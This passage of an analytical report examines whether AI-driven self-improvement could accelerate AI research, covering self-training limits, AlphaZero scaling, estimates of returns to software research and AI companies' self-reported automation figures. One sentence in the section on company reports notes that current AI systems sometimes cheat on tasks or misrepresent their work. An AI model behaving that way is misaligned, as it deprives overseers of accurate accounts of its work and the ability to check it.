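Errors that all go in the same direction are harder to contain. Suppose that each model also makes the pattern rarer than in its training text, by 1 per cent of the true frequency. With 10 per cent new real text, the frequency would settle about 10 per cent too low. In the growing collection, it would be about 5 per cent too low after 100 generations and would keep falling, but more and more slowly. Mixing in real data therefore avoids collapse only if there is enough of it to correct the errors the models share.

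A reliable check can serve much the same purpose as real text, because it also brings in information from outside the model. A loop that keeps only correct answers won't drift at random, but it can still lose variety, as happened when the number of strategies per question fell.

### The gap between producing and verifying answers

It is often easier to check an answer than to find one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes less time than solving it. But for some questions, such as the population of a village in 1850, a model without access to records needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give one. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in accuracy that a model gets by filtering its answers with its own judgement. Where the gap is zero, a model can't learn anything from judging its own answers.

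Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are correct, and that it accepts correct answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate f. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

p·a/(p·a + (1 − p)·f)

If p is 20 per cent, a is 90 per cent and f is 30 per cent, 43 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. The filter multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by a/f, which is 3 here. If a equals f, the accuracy doesn't change.

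The gap tends to close as the model answers more accurately. With the same filter, a model that starts at 80 per cent rises to 92, a gain of 12 points instead of 23. To keep improving, the model has to get better at judging answers as well as producing them. Larger models are usually better at both, so scale could widen the gap or narrow it. A self-training loop gets stronger with scale only if a/f rises fast enough to make up for having fewer mistakes left to correct.

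### How many rounds help

A common claim is that repeated self-training stops helping after one or two cycles. That can easily happen when the checker never catches some kinds of mistake. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 70 per cent contain mistakes that the checker catches four times out of five, and 10 per cent contain mistakes that it never catches. Suppose also that the checker accepts every correct answer, and that each new model produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the answers accepted from the previous model.

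| Round of self-training | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| Start | 20% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 65% |
| Limit | 67% |

Almost all of the gain comes in the first two rounds. After that, the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the checker can't detect. Repeating the loop doesn't remove them, and their share of the answers has grown from 10 to more than 30 per cent. Something similar happened in the chess experiments, where RL on hard puzzles sometimes strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. The checker there was exact, but the model seldom found the right move, so it had little to learn from.

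But the claim does not hold in general. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues went through 7,400 rounds of generating, scoring and updating, and the pass rate was still following the predicted curve at the end. Each round was much smaller than a typical cycle of self-training, in which a laboratory generates a whole new dataset before retraining the model. The number of cycles therefore means little unless their size and the quality of the checker are also known.

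In RL, problems can be reused many times before performance suffers. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Repeating a set 25 times did no significant harm compared with using new problems, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. The model writes new answers each time it sees a problem, so it still trains on new data.

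Whether good checks exist seems to determine where researchers have built self-improvement loops. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69 per cent relied on a machine-checkable target, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted 55 loops across 22 subjects. All but two used checks no harder than running a program, running a simulation or reproducing a published result. Subjects with easier checks had more loops, even after the researchers adjusted for model capability in each subject.

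This survey counts what researchers chose to build and publish, so it can't show that self-training would fail in history or law. But it helps identify which parts of AI research are most open to self-training. A program can measure how fast a training run reaches a given loss, so AI agents that improve training code get clear feedback. Checking whether a research direction was worth pursuing is much harder and may take months.

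### AlphaZero and the game of Go

Board games provide the clearest case of a system that outgrew human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games. AlphaZero skipped that stage and started from random play. Shen and colleagues note that it learned stronger play from games against itself alone.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains how AlphaZero's training loop works. A neural network suggests moves for a given board position. A search program uses the network to explore what might happen after each move, and the two together play better than the network alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself using the search, and the network trains on those games until it can make similar choices without searching. The search then starts from a better network and finds even better moves, so in effect it continues to improve on the network's own choices.

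Go suited this method because its rules are simple and exact, so a computer can play out any line of moves without acting in the real world. Every game has a definite result that nobody needs to judge, and each takes so little compute that a system can play millions. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the games never become too easy or too hard. AI research has some automatic scores, but the only way to simulate a large training run exactly is to carry it out, and each run is expensive.

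Returns diminished even under these ideal conditions. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, another board game, on boards of different sizes. Each network improved, then levelled off, and further progress required a larger network. With the best network for each compute budget, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also improved very little over a long final stretch of training, according to *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022).

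Gaining 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 18, so whether the return is poor depends on the unit, as it did with the chess programs. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that, in general, a logarithmic law in Elo is a power law in playing strength. In Hex, the exponent is about 1.25, so strength measured by the odds rises slightly faster than compute.

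Jones also found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used to search during a game of Hex. In Ord's reading of the o1 charts, ten times the RL compute was worth only about three times the inference compute, so the exchange rate varies greatly between systems. Ord's estimate of a million-fold increase in RL compute is sensitive to this rate. It assumed that a hundred times the pretraining compute was worth about a thousand times the inference compute. Jones's result would make it worth 225 times, which would reduce the estimate to about 50,000-fold, still an enormous increase.

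### When the training data improves with the model

For a fixed method, RL and self-play share the main feature of the pretraining laws in that each further gain eventually takes more compute. But the curves can have very different shapes. Pretraining loss approaches its floor slowly, over many orders of magnitude of compute, while an RL run on one set of problems may reach its ceiling within one or two.

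The most important difference is in the data. In the Chinchilla formula, more training means more tokens from the same source, which doesn't improve when the model does. In a self-training loop, a better model can attempt harder problems, write better answers and perhaps check those answers more accurately. One round of training can therefore raise the limit on what the next round can achieve.

Suppose a model trains until it reaches its ceiling, then uses its new ability to produce data that raises the ceiling by a fraction s of the gain it has just made. This fraction plays the same role as k, Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, so the gains die out if s stays well below 1 and don't shrink if it stays at 1 or above. In Go, exact rules and search kept producing better data until play was far beyond human level. In a subject where the model has to judge its own work, s could fall quickly as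 the remaining mistakes become harder for it to find.

Researchers can't estimate s from the curves of Khatri and colleagues, because each curve describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Researchers could measure s by letting successive models create their own problems and checks, training each model until its performance levels off, and comparing the ceilings on an outside test that none of the models helped write. They would have to keep the compute for each round constant, since otherwise a rising ceiling might only reflect more compute.

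## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

Without such experiments, researchers have to estimate how strong the feedback loop is from indirect evidence. Some compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, and others ask engineers how much AI helps them. AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

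Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, exceeds 1 and nothing else limits it. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using data from a period when people did the work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a rough estimate of r. Across many kinds of algorithm, most of them unrelated to AI, the median improvement on large datasets was 28 per cent a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. The ratio of the two rates gives an r of about 4, a figure Eth and Davidson advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

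Estimates for particular fields are mostly lower. Tadepalli compares results from three other teams. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models.

| Estimate | Field | Method | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | Statistical fit to past progress | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
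| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Growth in training efficiency against research input | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Growth in training efficiency against number of published authors | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | The same | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | Judgement based on several fields | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 on fixed hardware |

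Only one of the field estimates has a range entirely above 1. The ranges are wide partly because r is a ratio of two poorly known growth rates. For language models, the study that Epoch AI summarised found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as staff numbers at the leading AI companies, r would be about 1.1. But given the uncertainty in the halving time alone, r could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1.

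The choice of whom to count as a researcher matters even more. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field. As Chan and colleagues point out, a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also drove progress, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts r if the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contributed. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff grow by only about 23 per cent a year across the whole sector, more slowly than at the leading companies. At his baseline of 2.5-fold efficiency growth a year, r is slightly above 1 if only the leading companies' staff count and more than 4 if the whole sector's staff do. If experimental compute also counts as a research input, r falls to 0.8.

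The true value could also be higher or lower for other reasons. The historical estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. Forethought therefore halves its estimate when it assumes fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after pretraining. Forethought suggests that accounting for either one might double r, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

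Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. In an example from Forethought, software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

Chan and colleagues make a similar projection from the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which are q = 1.40 for the returns to parallel effort and b = 1.01 for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, each later one would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

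But a q of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress in a year, whereas most models assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If q is capped at 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months, so the same r can lead to quite different speeds. Both projections assume that compute and data don't run short.

### How much research one point of capability adds

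Estimates of r apply to the case where AI would do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI that does only part of it already helps enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

1. **The return to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so this number is 1.
2. **The response of capability to efficiency.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute went with about 4.5 more points on the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
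3. **The response of research effort to capability.** They have almost no evidence for this number, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

A model that scores one point higher on the index has to make research about 15 per cent (1/6.5) more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

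To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which would give the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

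Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain over the 16 points was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent. The survey answers also concern engineers' work, but research needs experimental compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

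An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. For example, if the first eight points had made engineers 1.4 times as productive and the next eight had raised the total to four times, the gain per point would have risen from about 4 to 14 per cent. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues do think the return is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues likewise read the calibration as showing that the gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it.

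The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The calculations below use other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and still assume that research effort grows threefold a year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the frontier | 18% |
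| 3 times | Pretraining, the value they use | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the last estimate, the reported 9 per cent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the required gain. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such growth meant that research effort was rising fivefold a year instead of threefold, the required gain would rise from 15 to 23 per cent. The finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore reasonable but not secure, and the true efficiency growth inside the leading companies could overturn it.

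### Efficiency returns and capability returns

Tadepalli calibrates the two conditions from his model of research tasks. Both the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run and the share of tasks they can do have to grow fast enough. He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1.

The efficiency return is an estimate of r, with efficiency defined as the useful work a model does with a given amount of compute. Few studies measure this directly, so Tadepalli combines one that does with three that measure something related. He compares the weighted average with staff growth at the leading AI companies, which he estimates at about 2.4-fold a year. The last column shows the return each source would give by itself.

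| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

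The weighted result is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling cumulative research input makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than is needed to sustain the next doubling.

This result depends heavily on the weights. The return would be 0.92 if all four sources counted equally, and about 1.26 without the last source. One reason to drop the last source is that its estimate of 0.10 looks too low. It excludes the largest discoveries because their benefits grow with scale, but a laboratory on fixed hardware would still get a one-off gain from such a discovery. One reason to weight the sources equally is that the first, though closest to the quantity the model uses, relies on prices for a small number of open models over about a year and a half.

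The capability return takes more steps to calculate.

1. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is nearly sevenfold growth a year.
2. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth (on a logarithmic scale) to better software and the rest to more compute. Software alone would lengthen the horizon about 2.4-fold a year.
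3. He then estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks. In the spread he fits, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Software progress therefore reduces the human share by about 69 per cent a year.
4. Tasks are complements, so the work left to people limits total research output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, reducing the human share by 69 per cent raises this limit about 20-fold.

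The limit grows much faster than the research effort used to raise it. The capability return is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The third step is the weakest because Tadepalli fits the spread of research work to tasks that METR timed people on, and only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a real research project can last months. If he fits the spread to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. The return falls by a similar amount if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and with both changes it is about 0.5. His baseline uses values near the favourable end of both ranges, which is why the median in his simulations is 2.01 instead of 3.45.

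METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and require little knowledge of their wider context. The model assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. If AI still can't do some short tasks, such as deciding whether to trust a surprising result, the human share will shrink more slowly than the model predicts.

Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The two conditions held together in 49 per cent of the draws.

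| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He says that 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and nobody knows how likely the true values are to fall in any given part of them. The figure also depends on the model being right, but the model leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of it could prevent acceleration even when both of his conditions hold.

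The finding that efficiency has the lower of the two returns is more robust, holding in 80 per cent of the draws. Efficiency growth also affects the outcome more than any other input. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth. Learning the true value of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the variance in the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

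Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much recent models have helped with research so far, and they find the loop too weak. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if past trends in efficiency and task length continued, and finds acceleration in about half of the draws. These results are compatible because a loop could be well below the threshold in 2026 and pass it later as AI took over more tasks. Both calibrations depend on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which outside researchers can't measure well because AI companies have published little about their training compute since 2024.

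### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of research automation. In September 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's work on developing models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads".

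This rise is very fast, but it doesn't show that research sped up at a similar rate. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also assists with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because people have to check its work. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, which makes checking more important.

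If Anthropic updated the weights each month, a task's weight would shrink once AI took it over, because people would then spend little time on it. The index could stay flat while automation continued. If the weights stayed fixed, the index would miss new kinds of work that automation created, such as supervising large numbers of agents. Outside researchers can't examine these effects because Anthropic published only totals, without the list of tasks or the separate ratings. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings.

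Anthropic's other figures measure research output less directly. AI's share of the code that the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The number of lines that each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Agents may write longer programs than people for the same purpose, so an eightfold rise in lines doesn't necessarily mean an eightfold rise in useful software, let alone in discoveries.

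Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant comparison, in which Anthropic tested Claude's research decisions against those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. These results bear on whether AI can go beyond carrying out instructions and choose good research directions, an ability that Tadepalli's time horizons hardly measure. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the 64 per cent figure doesn't measure how much more progress the better choices would bring.

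OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding agents' share of research compute measures input. It shows that the company thought the agents were worth much more compute, which is indirect evidence that they were useful. It is only weak evidence of how useful they were, since a share can grow 100-fold by going from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration as an example of a company reporting that AI has sped up its research. However, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

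All these figures are self-reported, and the companies have mixed incentives, since evidence of fast automation may attract both investors and regulation. The figures' main weakness is that they measure how much AI the companies use, or how people feel about it, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much faster algorithms improve.

METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, comes closer to measuring that. METR compared what human contributors and AI agents achieved for the same money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending more on people continued to bring improvements. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that buying more AI labour does little to improve algorithms at present. If so, the feedback loop from adding more AI researchers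 is weak, even if each new model is more useful than the last. The evidence is thin, because the agents' cost curve comes from a single run on one small optimisation problem. A later model could also make more progress before stalling.

### Which trends could reveal acceleration

El Louadi argued that progress shows no inflection, based on a loss curve he had calculated from compute. Real measurements could test this better, but none of the available data series isolates AI's contribution.

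Pretraining loss is the least suitable measure, because it approaches a floor even when efficiency is accelerating, and it can't be compared between models that use different text or tokenisers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this purpose better because it has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Steady exponential growth in effective compute should therefore raise the index steadily, and faster growth should bend the line upward. But effective compute combines hardware and software. The table uses the slope from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Its first row assumes training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, both close to published estimates. The other rows are hypothetical.

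| Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Index points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 13.5 times | 17 |
| 4.5 times | 9 times | 40.5 times | 24 |
| 1.5 times | 9 times | 13.5 times | 17 |
| 13.5 times | 3 times | 40.5 times | 24 |

In the second row, software efficiency grows twice as fast as in the first, and the index bends upward. In the third row, software accelerates by the same amount, but shortages of power or money slow the growth of compute, so the index follows the same straight line as in the first row. In the fourth row, the index bends upward because companies have bought more chips, although software progress is no faster than in the first. The shape of the index alone therefore doesn't show whether software progress has accelerated.

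Time horizons have already started growing faster. METR found that they doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023, and Chan and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three months since 2024. So not every measure of progress has followed an unchanging trend. But this is weak evidence of self-improvement. Part of the faster period came before Claude Code, when studies found no clear benefit from AI assistance. Tadepalli attributes about half of the growth to more compute, and new training methods such as reinforcement learning may explain some of the rest.

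Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR's suite contains 31 tasks that it estimates would take a person eight hours or more, but it has human completion times for only five of them. If models can complete most of the long tasks, the suite can't show whether growth in their horizon is speeding up or slowing down. An acceleration might therefore begin at the horizon lengths where the measurements become unreliable.

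Algorithmic efficiency is the most direct measure of self-sustaining acceleration, which is defined by how efficiency grows when inputs are fixed. Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so errors in the compute figures cause errors in the estimates. Methods whose benefits grow with scale also distort the estimates whenever compute rises.

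Even a perfect record of efficiency wouldn't separate AI's contribution from people's. Companies have been hiring quickly, and in the growth model a faster rise in staff eventually makes efficiency grow faster too. That growth would end when the hiring slowed. AI's contribution could also be missed. If a company stopped hiring and kept its compute constant, yet efficiency continued to triple every year, a chart would show no inflection. But if q and b are both 1, the growth rate without AI's help should fall to a third of its starting value by the time efficiency has tripled. If it stayed the same, AI would have to be making up the difference, and the loop would be exactly at the threshold.

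A real acceleration in efficiency growth could also be temporary. If AI doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, efficiency would grow twice as fast at first, then gradually return to its earlier pace as the easier ideas ran out. It would be hard to tell from a few quarters of faster growth whether the cause was a one-off gain or a self-sustaining one.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to track efficiency at a fixed training scale along with all the inputs to research: human staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI agents. If research were accelerating, efficiency growth would keep rising even when staff and total compute did not. The NanoGPT speedrun holds the chips and the target constant, but nobody controls how many people enter or how long they work. Outside researchers have rough estimates of the leading companies' staff numbers and total compute,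 but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI agents for research.
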